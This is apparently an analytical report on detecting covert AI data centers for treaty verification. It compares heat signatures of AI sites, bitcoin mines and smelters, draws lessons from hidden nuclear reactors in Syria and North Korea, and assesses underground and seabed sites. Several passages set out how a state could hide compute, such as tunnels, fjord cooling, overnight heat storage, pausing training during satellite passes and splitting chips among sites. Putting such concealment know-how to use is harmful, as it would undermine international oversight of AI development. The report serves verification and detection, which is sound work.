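The AI example is CB4, the fourth large AI building at Lake Mariner. Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project* gives its area as 330,000 square feet, or about 30,700 square meters. Baxtel's *TeraWulf Completes Latest Data Center at New York's Lake Mariner Campus* (2026) gives its capacity as 168 MW. If this is IT power and the PUE is 1.2, the building will reject about 202 MW at full load, or 6.6 kilowatts per square meter. A 120-kilowatt cabinet occupies roughly half a square meter, so its heat is about 35 times as concentrated. The building's average is lower because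 its area also includes aisles, pipes, electrical rooms and other equipment.

Lake Mariner had 245 MW of bitcoin mining machines in September 2025. If shelves ten machines high ran along both sides of a shed 20 meters wide, with a 3.5-kilowatt machine every 20 centimeters, the shed would give off 17.5 kilowatts per square meter. Electrical rooms and wider gaps between machines might lower this to 10. At these densities, the mine would need 14,000 to 25,000 square meters of sheds, which is less space than CB4 takes up, although the mine gives off more heat.

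The Qatalum smelter in Qatar can make 648,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, according to the US Geological Survey. At 13 megawatt-hours per tonne, it would draw about 960 MW and reject about 480 MW of heat. A smelter of that size typically has around 4.5 kilometers of halls about 30 meters wide, or 135,000 square meters, so the heat would average about 3.6 kilowatts per square meter. In March 2026, one of Qatalum's owners announced a cut to about 60 percent of capacity because of disrupted energy supplies, which would lower the average to about 2.1 kilowatts per square meter.

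| | AI data center | Bitcoin mine | Aluminum smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of electricity that becomes heat | Nearly all | Nearly all | About half |
| Where the heat leaves | Outdoor coolers | Vents in sheds, or outdoor coolers | Roof vents and exhaust ducts |
| Usual temperature of the air or liquid carrying heat from the machines | 30 to 60°C | 30 to 60°C | 100 to 150°C in exhaust gas |
| Heat per square meter of building | 6.6 kW | 10 to 17.5 kW | 3.6 kW |
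| Backup generators for the full load | Usual | Rare | Rare |
| Daily freight | Little | Little | Hundreds of tonnes |

The areas for the mine and the smelter are estimates from typical layouts, and a different design could easily change either by a factor of two. CB4's figure depends on whether all 330,000 square feet are on one level. If the building had two equal floors, an analyst measuring its roof would get 13 kilowatts per square meter, in the middle of the mine's range. Heat per square meter may help an analyst spot an ordinary warehouse, but it cannot distinguish AI from mining.

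### A mine and an AI site on one campus

An analyst who treats the whole Lake Mariner campus as one source of heat could greatly overestimate its AI capacity. Its owner, TeraWulf, began by mining bitcoin there at a closed coal plant that already had power lines and a substation. TeraWulf (2025) reported that on September 30, 2025, the campus had 245 MW of mining capacity and 22.5 MW for high-performance computing, which covers the AI buildings.

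Suppose an analyst had detected the heat from all 267.5 MW and assumed it came from an AI data center with a PUE of 1.2. Using the chips that Epoch AI thinks Core42 uses there, the analyst would have calculated about 277,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for that date is 20,000, so the analyst's figure would have been about 14 times too high.

Examining each building separately works much better. Data Center Richness describes a rooftop superstructure on CB4 for dozens of cooling units, part of a frame with 5,600 tons of steel. In an image from March 2, 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 cooling units on the roof while the building's shell was still under construction. Builders usually add coolers later, so an analyst could have recognized this building's purpose unusually early. No operator would put up so much steel for mining machines that can be cooled with outdoor air, although water-cooled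 machines might need a similar structure.

Sound is another clue for an inspector near the fence. Small, fast fans in an open shed make a louder, higher-pitched sound than large, slow ones, but an operator can muffle small fans or install noisy large ones. Residents complained about noise from TeraWulf's mining hardware. The company added equipment to reduce it and chose low-noise coolers for the new buildings.

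Heat from one part of the campus can also hide an idle building in another. TeraWulf announced in February 2026 that half of the second AI building was operating, and Epoch AI counts the whole building as operational from March 31. But a drone video from May 8 showed none of its cooling fans moving, which suggests that the building was doing little or nothing, even on a cool spring day. If the mining sheds were running, a Landsat image with 100-meter pixels could have shown a warm campus without revealing that this building was idle. Epoch AI judged the building operational from satellite images in July.

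A building's use can also change. TeraWulf's small Wulf Den building started as a 2 MW mining trial and now holds high-density computers. According to Data Center Richness, radiators in the cabinets' rear doors cool them. The conversion would have been hard to notice from a satellite if TeraWulf kept the shell and most of the outdoor equipment.

The campus has shifted quickly from mining to AI. Griffin (2026), in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that 102 MW earned rent from AI and similar tenants in the third quarter of 2026, which matches the combined capacity of Wulf Den and the first three large AI buildings. Half of CB4 was also receiving power by early November. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports that mining revenue fell 69.5 percent from a year earlier. If each megawatt of mining still earned as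 much as before, about 75 MW would have been running, down from 245 MW. The real figure could be much higher, because mining income also falls when bitcoin's price drops or competition grows. TeraWulf had planned to keep mining until at least the end of 2026, according to Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

In the meantime, rental income is a poor guide to the source of the heat. Leases brought in 83 percent of the company's revenue that quarter, but an AI tenant pays far more per megawatt than a miner earns, and may start paying before its computers are in heavy use. Mining could therefore have produced most of the heat even if it brought in only 17 percent of the revenue.

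Other mining companies are also moving into AI hosting. Core Scientific charged customers for 485 MW of hosting capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Lists of known mines therefore go out of date quickly, and analysts still have reason to watch the sites on them.

TeraWulf is turning a former Century Aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, into a campus for the AI company Anthropic. TeraWulf's *Our Sites* lists 401 MW of IT capacity within a total of 480 MW, which implies a PUE of about 1.2. Griffin reports that builders were installing foundation piles in November and that TeraWulf expects to deliver the site in phases from late 2027. The power lines look like a smelter's because they once served one, but the new coolers and the absence of alumina deliveries would reveal the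 change.

### Which differences hold up

The signs of a working smelter are reliable because the chemistry requires its operator to bring in alumina, take away metal and dispose of hot gas. The smelter's buildings alone are much weaker evidence, since computers could occupy them, so an analyst should check that freight is still moving and the exhaust system is still hot. An analyst could also compare the site's heat output with its electricity use, because a working smelter releases only about half its electricity as heat, while a data center or bitcoin mine releases nearly all of it. This requires measurements of both, however, and estimates of heat made from outside are often wrong by more than a factor of two.

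The evidence for telling mining from AI is only suggestive. An open shed with no outdoor coolers is probably a mine, because AI operators almost always want clean air, steady temperatures and dense cabinets. A site that shuts down whenever electricity is expensive is also more likely to be a mine. Rows of backup generators suggest AI, as does running through every power shortage. These signs all depend on what is profitable, and a government running an undeclared site may not care about profit. It could leave out the generators, since a training run can resume from a saved copy. It could also put air-cooled AI chips in a plain building with better filters.

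Mistaking an AI data center for a bitcoin mine matters more with new hardware. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a design in which each block of 1,152 chips needs 5 MW. Twenty blocks would use the example site's 100 MW and match about 200,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's preliminary figures. An analyst who mistook such a building for a water-cooled mine would miss more computing than any site in the earlier table could provide with the same power.

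For ordinary commercial designs, a sharp photograph and a few thermal images are often enough to tell an air-cooled bitcoin mine from an AI site. They are not enough to tell a water-cooled mine from an AI site, even when neither operator is hiding anything, and the task would be harder still if a state deliberately disguised its AI site as a mine. An inspector inside the building could tell which it was within a few minutes by looking at the network cables. A mining machine needs only one thin cable, while AI cabinets have thick bundles of fast copper or fiber connections because their chips cannot work together without them.

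## Learning from reactors and enrichment plants whose cooling was hidden

An inspector can examine a building's network cables only if somebody already suspects the building. Nobody has yet documented a state hiding a large AI data center to evade an agreement, so the best evidence about how such suspicions arise comes from nuclear weapons programs. Reactors that make plutonium and some plants that enrich uranium give off large amounts of waste heat, and governments have gone to great lengths to keep some of these sites secret.

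### A Syrian reactor with no cooling tower

Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor in a desert canyon near the Euphrates, in the Dair Alzour region. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how US officials identified the reactor.

By 2003, the officials believed that Syria and North Korea were probably cooperating on something nuclear but did not know where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dair Alzour region. Analysts then searched satellite images of the region and found a large building that already looked complete from outside. Syria had added thin walls and a light roof, which disguised an outline much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The analysts could not tell what the building was for. They saw no large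 electrical supply, no heavy ventilation and, "most importantly", no cooling system.

In the spring of 2007, the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken in and around the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images, and the officials considered the case conclusive.

The cooling system appeared at about the same time. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) that Syria laid pipes to the Euphrates that spring. The pipeline and pump house looked finished by early August. The officials could see no outdoor work left to do, so they assumed the reactor could start at any time. The cooling system helped them judge how close the reactor was to operating, but other intelligence had told them where to look.

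Hayden said that a foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor, but that the pipes would have left "little doubt" even without it. That is plausible, since analysts were already watching the building. But Hayden was praising his own agency after the fact, and Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog, wrote that he was suspicious of such accounts. The pipes would also have been a late warning. The builders added the outdoor cooling after the walls and roof, as happens at many data centers, and by then the reactor might have been only months from starting.

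People without access to secret intelligence found the building only after the bombing. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, identified it and a pump station on a commercial image from August 10, 2007, while searching for the target of the Israeli raid. That October, a post on Arms Control Wonk (2007) argued that if the site had a pump, its reactor could not be a copy of North Korea's gas-cooled reactor. A reader pointed out that the pump might serve a second cooling loop. In the US officials' reconstruction, carbon dioxide would have carried heat out of the reactor core and passed it to river water in heat exchangers. The pump was therefore compatible with a gas-cooled reactor, but recognizing this required knowing about the second loop.

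### Checking the pumps against the reactor

Syria had demolished and buried the ruins by the time inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, visited in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded, based partly on the cooling, that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

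The agency used the pumps to check a figure for the reactor's power that came from other evidence. It had received an allegation that the reactor resembled Yongbyon's, which produces 25 MW of heat, and it found that the building had comparable dimensions. From photographs and other information, it estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels, which is consistent with 25 MW or more. It then judged that the pumps could remove 25 MW of heat.

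The report gives no flow rate, but if the river water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, removing 25 MW of heat would take about 0.6 cubic meters of water a second. The same flow could remove 50 MW if the water warmed by 20 degrees. Pumping capacity can therefore rule out an estimate of a site's power that is far too high, but it cannot establish the actual power.

The layout of the pipes was stronger evidence. Syria said that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometers away, but the IAEA found that the pumping system was not connected to that plant before the bombing. Pipes took river water to the building, and another pipe returned water to the river downstream of the intake. The return pipe fits a cooling system, which sends back nearly all the water it takes in, better than a treatment plant, which supplies water to customers. After the bombing, Syria removed parts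 of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the treatment plant, which made the system match Syria's explanation.

Robert Kelley, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, disputed this reading in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015). He pointed out that the treatment plant had its own pipeline from the Euphrates, which was visible by 2004 but missing from the IAEA's diagram. Another line connected the plant to the suspect building. The plant stood about 50 meters above the building, so it could have supplied clean water by gravity during a power failure. Kelley considered the riverside pump house a backup at most, because it stood 60 meters below the building, had no fence, and would have sent silty water uphill with no reservoir on the way.

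Some of this criticism is fair, because an analyst who overlooks a pipeline may also misjudge where the heat goes. But Kelley does not explain the return pipe, and the US officials described an underground storage tank at the site, which would have provided some reserve. Kelley also wrote that US intelligence had only low confidence that the building was a reactor, but at the briefing officials expressed high confidence that it was. Their low confidence applied only to the claim that Syria meant the plutonium for weapons.

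The IAEA did not confirm the building's purpose until Syria had a new government. In August 2026, its inspectors began excavating a site linked to the old government's nuclear program, according to Newsday's *UN watchdog excavates suspected Syrian nuclear site as Damascus pledges safeguards* (2026). ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) covers the agency's finding that September, which no longer included the qualifier "very likely". Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that inspectors found 73 tonnes of uranium metal at a site that Syria had newly declared. These findings establish what the building was, but not which pipes would have done most of the cooling.

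### Watching Yongbyon after the tower came down

North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in June 2008, during talks about ending its nuclear program. It later restarted the reactor and cooled it with river water. Analysts could no longer look for vapor above the tower, so they looked for warm buildings and warm water.

For *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017), analysts at 38 North, a website that monitors the country, used ten of the nineteen thermal images available from the American satellite Landsat 7 for September 2016 to June 2017. Clouds made the November images unusable, and there were no night images. The analysts concluded that the reactor had either run intermittently at a low level or not run at all, except in December and January, when it appeared to be more active. An analyst checking on an AI site would want to know whether it was running at a low level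 or not at all, because a partly filled data center and an empty one have very different implications.

SatVu's *Use case* describes four sharper thermal images of Yongbyon from late 2023, taken by the company's first satellite with 3.5-meter pixels. The October 28 image showed little heat where an operating site should be warm, and haze obscured the November 17 image. On November 23, warm water was leaving a pumping station, and both the old reactor and a new light-water reactor were warm. By December 6, warm water was visible at two outlets. In an article SatVu quotes, 38 North concluded that the new reactor might be in testing or early operation.

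SatVu was advertising its product, but the sequence is more convincing than a single image because it shows the same outlets going from cool to warm within weeks, at a site whose layout analysts had studied for years. An analyst could monitor a known data center beside a river in the same way.

### Small reactors that Landsat missed

Physicists had worked out much of this method by 2000, when diplomats were discussing a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) concluded that commercial images could help confirm that declared reactors and enrichment plants had shut down. A companion article, *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000), gives many of the details.

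Large cooling towers are easy to see in ordinary photographs. An American spy satellite image from 1971, with a resolution of 1.8 meters, shows vapor above the towers of two Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7. Each tower was about 30 meters wide at the top, and the reactors averaged about 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat, ten and sixteen times the output of the example site.

Thermal images work well for detecting large discharges of warm water. In 1986, Landsat 5 images with 120-meter pixels showed that all four reactors at Chernobyl had stopped after the accident, because warm water no longer spread across their cooling pond. Zhang also cites images of a lake that cooled reactors at Mayak, in the Urals. The warmest water was 10 degrees above the rest of the lake in 1987 and 15 degrees above in 1993. Zhang writes that the last military reactor there had closed in 1990, so something else at Mayak must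 still have been releasing heat, but the 1993 image could not show what it was for.

For smaller sources, Zhang gives a detection threshold:

threshold = area of one pixel × smallest temperature difference the sensor can register

A source is detectable if its area, multiplied by how much warmer it is than its surroundings, exceeds the sensor's threshold. In square meters times degrees Celsius, the threshold was 7,000 to 14,000 for Landsat 5, about 2,000 to 4,000 for Landsat 7, and 1,600 for ASTER, a US-Japanese sensor with 90-meter pixels.

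The example site's 10,000 square meters of dry coolers, 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings, would score 100,000, far above all three thresholds. If the site used cooling towers instead, the openings of its sixteen fans would total about 380 square meters. An equally warm visible plume of that area would score only 3,800, which is below the threshold for Landsat 5 and borderline for Landsat 7. A plume that spread out after leaving the fans would score higher. The thresholds account only for the sensor's own limits, and sunlit roofs and other clutter can hide sources that score well above them.

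One test suggests that this pessimism about towers is justified. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, obtained the operating history of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory and compared Landsat 5 images from a day when it was running and a day when it was not. The reactor used cooling towers, and the image from the day it was running showed no convincing sign of heat, even though the analysts knew exactly where to look. The reactor was giving off half as much heat as the example site.

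### Hot roofs at an enrichment plant

Gaseous diffusion plants enrich uranium by forcing uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Compressors drive the gas, and Zhang says more than 90 percent of the electricity they use becomes heat. The American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, drew about 2,260 megawatts at full capacity, or about 6 kilowatts per square meter of its three process buildings. That is close to the 6.6 kilowatts per square meter estimated for CB4, an AI building at Lake Mariner.

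*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) measured the temperature of Portsmouth's roofs in two Landsat 5 images. The roofs were 11 to 12 degrees warmer than the scene average on a windy day in February 1991, and 18 to 22 degrees warmer on a calm day in March 1994. Bernstein calculated that heat from inside would account for about 14 degrees on the calm day and sunlight for about 5. The study had no image of the plant switched off, so it could not measure how much the sun alone would have warmed the roofs.

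By 1994, the plant's managers had shut down 85 to 90 percent of the equipment in one building. Its roof was 4 degrees cooler than the busiest building's, up from a difference of less than 1 degree in 1991. Bernstein did not consider this proof, because the supplier's image processing could account for about 2 degrees of the difference, and wind or changes in the roofs could account for more.

Hot roofs would be much less useful for finding computers than for finding diffusion plants. Diffusion equipment has to stay hot to keep the uranium a gas, so the air under Portsmouth's ceilings was about 60 degrees. By Bernstein's formula, the same roof over a 25-degree computer hall would be about 5 degrees warmer than the outside air on a 4-degree day. The better-insulated roof considered earlier would be at most half a degree warmer than the outside air.

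Smaller diffusion plants were also hard to detect. Zhang estimated that China's plant at Lanzhou would give off about 77 MW at its maximum capacity, but found no clear sign of heat in a Landsat 5 image from February 1989. The image does not show whether the plant was idle or the satellite could not detect its heat. A 2015 post on Arms Control Wonk used Landsat 8 images as part of the case that a Chinese diffusion plant was still operating, but noted that most nuclear facilities are not hot enough to stand out.

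Gas centrifuges have since removed most of the heat from enrichment. They use about a tenth as much energy as diffusion for the same enrichment, in buildings with about a tenth of the roof area, and do not need cooling towers. Zhang estimated that detecting one of these plants would take a sensor with 20-meter pixels that could measure a temperature difference of a tenth of a degree. AI chips are also becoming more efficient, by a factor of ten about every five years at the pace cited earlier.

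### How far the comparison holds

The example site would give off nearly five times as much heat as the Syrian reactor was meant to, but far less than the sites that Landsat detected easily.

| Site | Heat | Compared with example site | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dair Alzour, Syria | 25 MW, planned | 0.2 | None, since it never ran |
| Yongbyon, older reactor | 25 MW | 0.2 | Warm water and a warm building in 3.5-meter images |
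| Brookhaven research reactor | 60 MW | 0.5 | Nothing convincing from Landsat 5 |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant | 77 MW at most | 0.6 | Nothing evident from Landsat 5 |
| Tomsk-7, reactor EI-2 | 1,200 MW | 10 | Vapor in a photograph |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant | About 2,000 MW | 17 | Hot roofs and vapor in Landsat 5 images |

The Syrian site also shows that a building can use a river without standing on its bank. It was about 780 meters from the water and 60 meters above it. Pumping 2.9 cubic meters of water a second to that height, the flow needed at the example site, would take about 2.3 MW, or 2 percent of the example site's power.

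An AI data center would be harder to confirm than a reactor. Syria removed equipment, blew up the building and covered the remains with earth, but samples inspectors took in 2008 still contained particles of processed uranium. Computing leaves no comparable residue. If the operator removed the chips before an inspection, the inspectors might find only power lines, cooling equipment and empty halls, which could also belong to a bitcoin mine. Agreements would therefore need to give inspectors access quickly or track the chips.

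Computing is also easier to interrupt than plutonium production. A reactor must run for at least several weeks to make a useful amount of plutonium, and its fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so Zhang considered an image every few days sufficient. Training a large model can take just as long, but the operator can pause training when a satellite is due to pass overhead.

### Finding a site and interpreting one

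In each of these thermal studies, the analysts already knew where the site was. They could choose cloudless images, compare the same building on different dates, and sometimes check their conclusions against the owner's records. Verifying that a declared data center has shut down is a similar task. Zhang and von Hippel's conclusion in *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants Are Not Operating* (2000) applies only "in the absence of significant concealment efforts", and a state with an undeclared site would be making such efforts.

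Zhang was more hopeful about finding secret sites by their buildings than by their heat. American satellites photographed China's plutonium reactor at Jiuquan repeatedly in the 1960s. An image from October 1965 shows four finished cooling towers and two under construction, more than a year before the reactor was running. But Syria avoided this exposure by building no towers and laying its pipes late. Zhang expected satellite images mainly to help inspectors decide where to go, and thought they could not establish what a facility was doing.

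Kelley came closest to using a cooling clue to search for a site that nobody had yet suspected. Believing that Syria had built the treatment plant to serve the reactor, he searched the country's rivers and major cities for similar plants. He found one nearly identical plant, at Tibni, 10 kilometers from the first plant's intake. It was connected to a salt mine, which he thought might hold debris from the bombing or another hidden facility. He sent this analysis to the IAEA in 2010, and the agency replied that it was not convinced. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) mentions that inspectors visited a second, undisclosed location in August 2026, but Syrian officials had pointed it out to them.

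These cases cannot show how often concealment succeeds, because any reactor that stayed hidden is missing from the record.

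## Checking for heat sent underground or into the sea

Wasil and colleagues expected that a state could evade satellites by building underground or by pumping its heat into a large body of water. A state with a large site may need to do both. Rock absorbs heat very slowly, so an underground data center still needs cold water or large amounts of outside air.

### Why a mountain cannot absorb the heat

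The example site gives off about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ joules of heat a year, and a mountain contains enough rock to hold that much. Warming a cubic meter of granite by one degree Celsius takes about 2.2 million joules, so a cube of granite 440 meters on a side could store the year's heat by warming 20 degrees throughout.

But heat moves through granite so slowly that after a year, most of it is still within about 10 meters of where it entered. The operator would have to spread it over a huge area of rock. If the cooling system keeps the rock wall 20 degrees above its natural temperature, each square meter absorbs

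heat = 2 × conductivity × temperature rise × √(time ÷ (π × diffusivity))

Conductivity measures how readily heat flows through a material, and for granite it is about 3 watts per meter per degree. Diffusivity measures how fast a change in temperature spreads, and for granite it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ square meters per second. Over a year, the formula gives about 320 million joules per square meter, so the site would need about 12 square kilometers of wall. This is an underestimate, because in the formula the rock absorbs heat fastest at the start, while computers give off heat at a steady rate. Keeping the wall within 20 degrees of its starting temperature all year would take about 15 square kilometers.

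A tunnel 10 meters wide would have to be about 380 kilometers long to provide 12 square kilometers of wall, or perhaps 250 kilometers after accounting for heat spreading outward from the curved wall. Servers that accept hot coolant might let the wall warm by 40 degrees, which would halve these lengths, but the tunnel would still be far longer than anyone could plausibly dig.

Groundwater can carry heat away faster than dry rock conducts it. *UFC 3-410-03FA*, a US military design manual, warns that groundwater movement has a dominant effect on conditions in an underground space. But the example site would need 2.9 cubic meters of groundwater a second, the same flow as for once-through cooling, and that much water would probably surface somewhere as warm springs.

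Military engineers face the same problem in bunkers. The Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) tells them to reject all heat to the atmosphere in peacetime, for example through a surface cooling tower. During and after an attack, the deepest bunkers switch to a closed, water-filled cavity, but only for a limited time. *Field test of a steam condenser heat sink concept*, by Quinn, Aamot and Greenberg, reports a test of rock tunnels as a place to condense steam from an underground power plant, also under a temporary load.

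An operator could still mislead an analyst by storing heat in a reservoir overnight. About 65,000 cubic meters of water, warming by 20 degrees, could hold twelve hours of the example site's heat. The outdoor coolers could then stay cold all night, when thermal images are most informative, and release twice as much heat during the day. An analyst who finds cold coolers at night at a suspected underground site should therefore order daytime images too.

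### Norwegian data centers inside mountains

Miller (2026) writes in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* that most underground data centers occupy existing mines, caves or military shelters. Examples include a 1943 civil defense bunker under Stockholm and a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania.

The Lefdal mine in western Norway shows how an underground site can reject nearly as much heat as the example site. Its computers are 700 meters inside a mountain, in a former olivine mine. According to DCD's *Data mining* (2025), 80 MW of its capacity is in use. Pumps bring in water from a fjord 500 meters deep, and twelve heat exchangers, each rated at 7.5 MW, transfer heat to it from the building's own water loop. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* puts the fjord water at 8 degrees. Sixteen of these heat exchangers could handle the example site's 120 MW.

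From outside, the site blends into the rock face. Its commercial director told DCD that an ordinary data center would be a big gray building, "but we're hidden". Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports that the company put its new transformers in halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. An analyst therefore might not find a substation beside the entrance, although the site still needs a connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network.

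Green Mountain, another Norwegian operator, has run a data center in a former NATO ammunition store at Rennesøy since 2013. It draws fjord water from 100 meters down. DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026) says that the cold rock also reduces the need for cooling. This may be true for a lightly loaded hall, but rock contributes little at a large site. A granite surface of 100,000 square meters, held at 20 degrees above its natural temperature, would be absorbing only about half a megawatt after a year. Lefdal has 120,000 square meters of floor. If its floors, walls and ceilings came to 400,000 square meters of bare rock, the example site's heat would warm those surfaces by 20 degrees in about six hours.

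Lefdal is strong evidence that a state could operate a large AI site without any outdoor cooling machines. Such a site need not be expensive, since the operator told Capacity Media that reusing a mine cuts construction costs to 40 to 50 percent of those above ground. The mine also does not need to be on the shore. Pumping the example site's cooling water through 10 kilometers of 1.4-meter pipe on level ground would take about 0.6 MW each way, so the round trip would use about 1 percent of the site's power. The Soviet Union similarly used the Yenisei River to cool underground plutonium reactors at Zheleznogorsk.

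An analyst checking the water for a discharge has to allow for the season. If the operator draws fjord water at 8°C and warms it by 5°C, it returns at 13°C. In winter that is warmer than the surface, but in summer it may be several degrees colder, so the discharge could appear as a cold patch. If the operator releases the water at depth, there may be no patch on the surface.

### Looking for shafts, spoil and power lines

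Without a river, lake or sea nearby, the heat must go into the air. The operator could pipe it to dry coolers or cooling towers on the surface, which would look like those of any other site. Alternatively, the operator could blow air through the mine. The example site would need 6,900 cubic meters of air a second, which at 15 meters a second would require six exhaust shafts, each 10 meters across, and six more for intake. The Department of the Army warns that fan power quickly becomes the largest overhead load once pressure losses exceed about 5 inches of water, or 1,250 pascals. At that pressure, the example site's fans would use about 12 MW, more than half its overhead. A large working mine might need only 1,000 cubic meters of air a second, so ventilation on this scale would itself be suspicious.

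Construction gives an analyst more to look for. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) reviewed methods of studying underground sites in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, a report for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They considered satellite images promising because new excavation leaves spoil heaps, tunnel entrances and power lines. If the example site had 12-meter-high halls and the same floor area per megawatt as CB4, its builders would have to remove about 220,000 cubic meters of rock. That is about 600,000 tonnes, or 24,000 loads in 25-tonne trucks.

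Radar satellites can also measure the ground sinking above a shallow tunnel, by comparing the phase of the reflected waves in two images taken months apart. Happer and colleagues describe a tunnel 4.25 meters wide in English clay, 13.4 meters below the surface. The ground above it had sunk by 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and by 8 centimeters after 504 days. Because the ground kept sinking, a satellite could detect the tunnel even if it took its first image after the digging had finished. Halls hundreds of meters inside hard rock would cause much less movement than a shallow tunnel in soil.

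Several other methods require getting close. An aircraft with magnetic sensors can trace a power cable buried up to 100 meters deep, which would help at a site like Lefdal with no substation outside. Vibration sensors can detect machinery through rock, but they must be within about 200 to 600 meters to pick up the higher frequencies. Happer and colleagues also suggested looking for the shimmer of hot exhaust air. They calculated that an observer 3 kilometers away could easily see it through a lens 6 centimeters wide if the view behind the vent extended to 10 kilometers. The shimmer is very hard to see from a satellite because the ground is only a few meters behind the hot air. ASNT reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory detected a tunnel by sending sound upward from boreholes, but only inspectors with permission to drill could use this method.

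A state that reuses an old mine avoids most of the digging. But governments and geologists usually know where large mines and bunkers are, so analysts can list them and check each one for new power lines, widened roads, shafts, or trenches leading to water. The operator might dig those trenches late, as Syria did at Dair Alzour.

Splitting the computers among many sites would make this search much harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A site with 5,000 H100s would need roughly 370 cubic meters of cooling air a second, which a working mine's ordinary ventilation could supply.

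### Data centers on the seabed

An operator can also put the computers themselves in the water. In an underwater data center, sealed steel containers called pods stand on the seabed, connected to shore by a cable that carries power and data. Either pumps carry seawater through heat exchangers inside the pod, or the servers sit in a liquid that passes their heat through the pod's walls. Cooling takes very little electricity. It used 3 percent of total power in Microsoft's Project Natick, which tested pods from 2015 to 2020.

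Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They estimated that the computers would need 150 to 200 MW, which submarine cables can easily deliver. At 2 MW per pod, this would take 75 to 100 pods, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares if their centers were 15 to 30 meters apart.

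No existing system is close to this size. The Chinese company HiCloud has two commercial pods off Hainan, each about 18 meters long, with some 800 servers between them. It plans a hundred pods. Its newer site off Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was using 2.3 MW in May 2026.

| Site | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Project Natick, Scotland | 0.24 MW | Ended in 2020 |
| HiCloud, Shanghai, first phase | 2.3 MW | Operating |
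| HiCloud, Shanghai, complete | 24 MW | Planned |
| Lefdal mine, Norway | 80 MW | Operating |
| Seabed site studied by Teague and colleagues | 150 to 200 MW | Hypothetical |

The gap could be much smaller for a state with the newest chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates 51,000 on 42 MW. At those ratios, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 35 to 82 MW, or 18 to 41 pods. The same computing capacity would need about 210 MW with the Huawei chips at Horinger. The range Teague and colleagues chose therefore suits a state using older or less efficient hardware.

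### Whether the sea surface would warm

To estimate how much the pods would warm the sea, Teague and colleagues divided their heat by the heat capacity of the water flowing past them:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

A cubic meter of seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm by one degree. The researchers assumed 200 MW of heat, a cluster 100 meters wide, and mixing through 10 meters of water, as might happen in summer. They took 0.3 degrees as the most warming an operator could risk, because sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees even in relatively stable regions. To stay within that limit, the current has to be at least 0.17 meters a second, about an eighth of walking speed. They say most coastal currents are much faster.

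Their threshold may make hiding the heat look easier than it is. Natural variation shifts between images but the pods don't move, so an analyst could average many images of the same place. Nine independent images would cut the random variation to a third. Tidal currents also nearly stop several times a day in many places. If all the heat stayed above the cluster for one hour of still water, 200 MW would warm the top 10 meters over one hectare by 1.8 degrees. A Landsat image taken then might show the warming, but in only one or two pixels.

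However, the calculation depends on the heat reaching the surface. The pods off Hainan are about 35 meters down, and in summer the warm upper layer of the sea floats on colder, denser water. Slightly warmed water from the pods could spread out below that layer and never appear in a thermal image. On balance, I don't expect satellites to find such a site in open, moving water.

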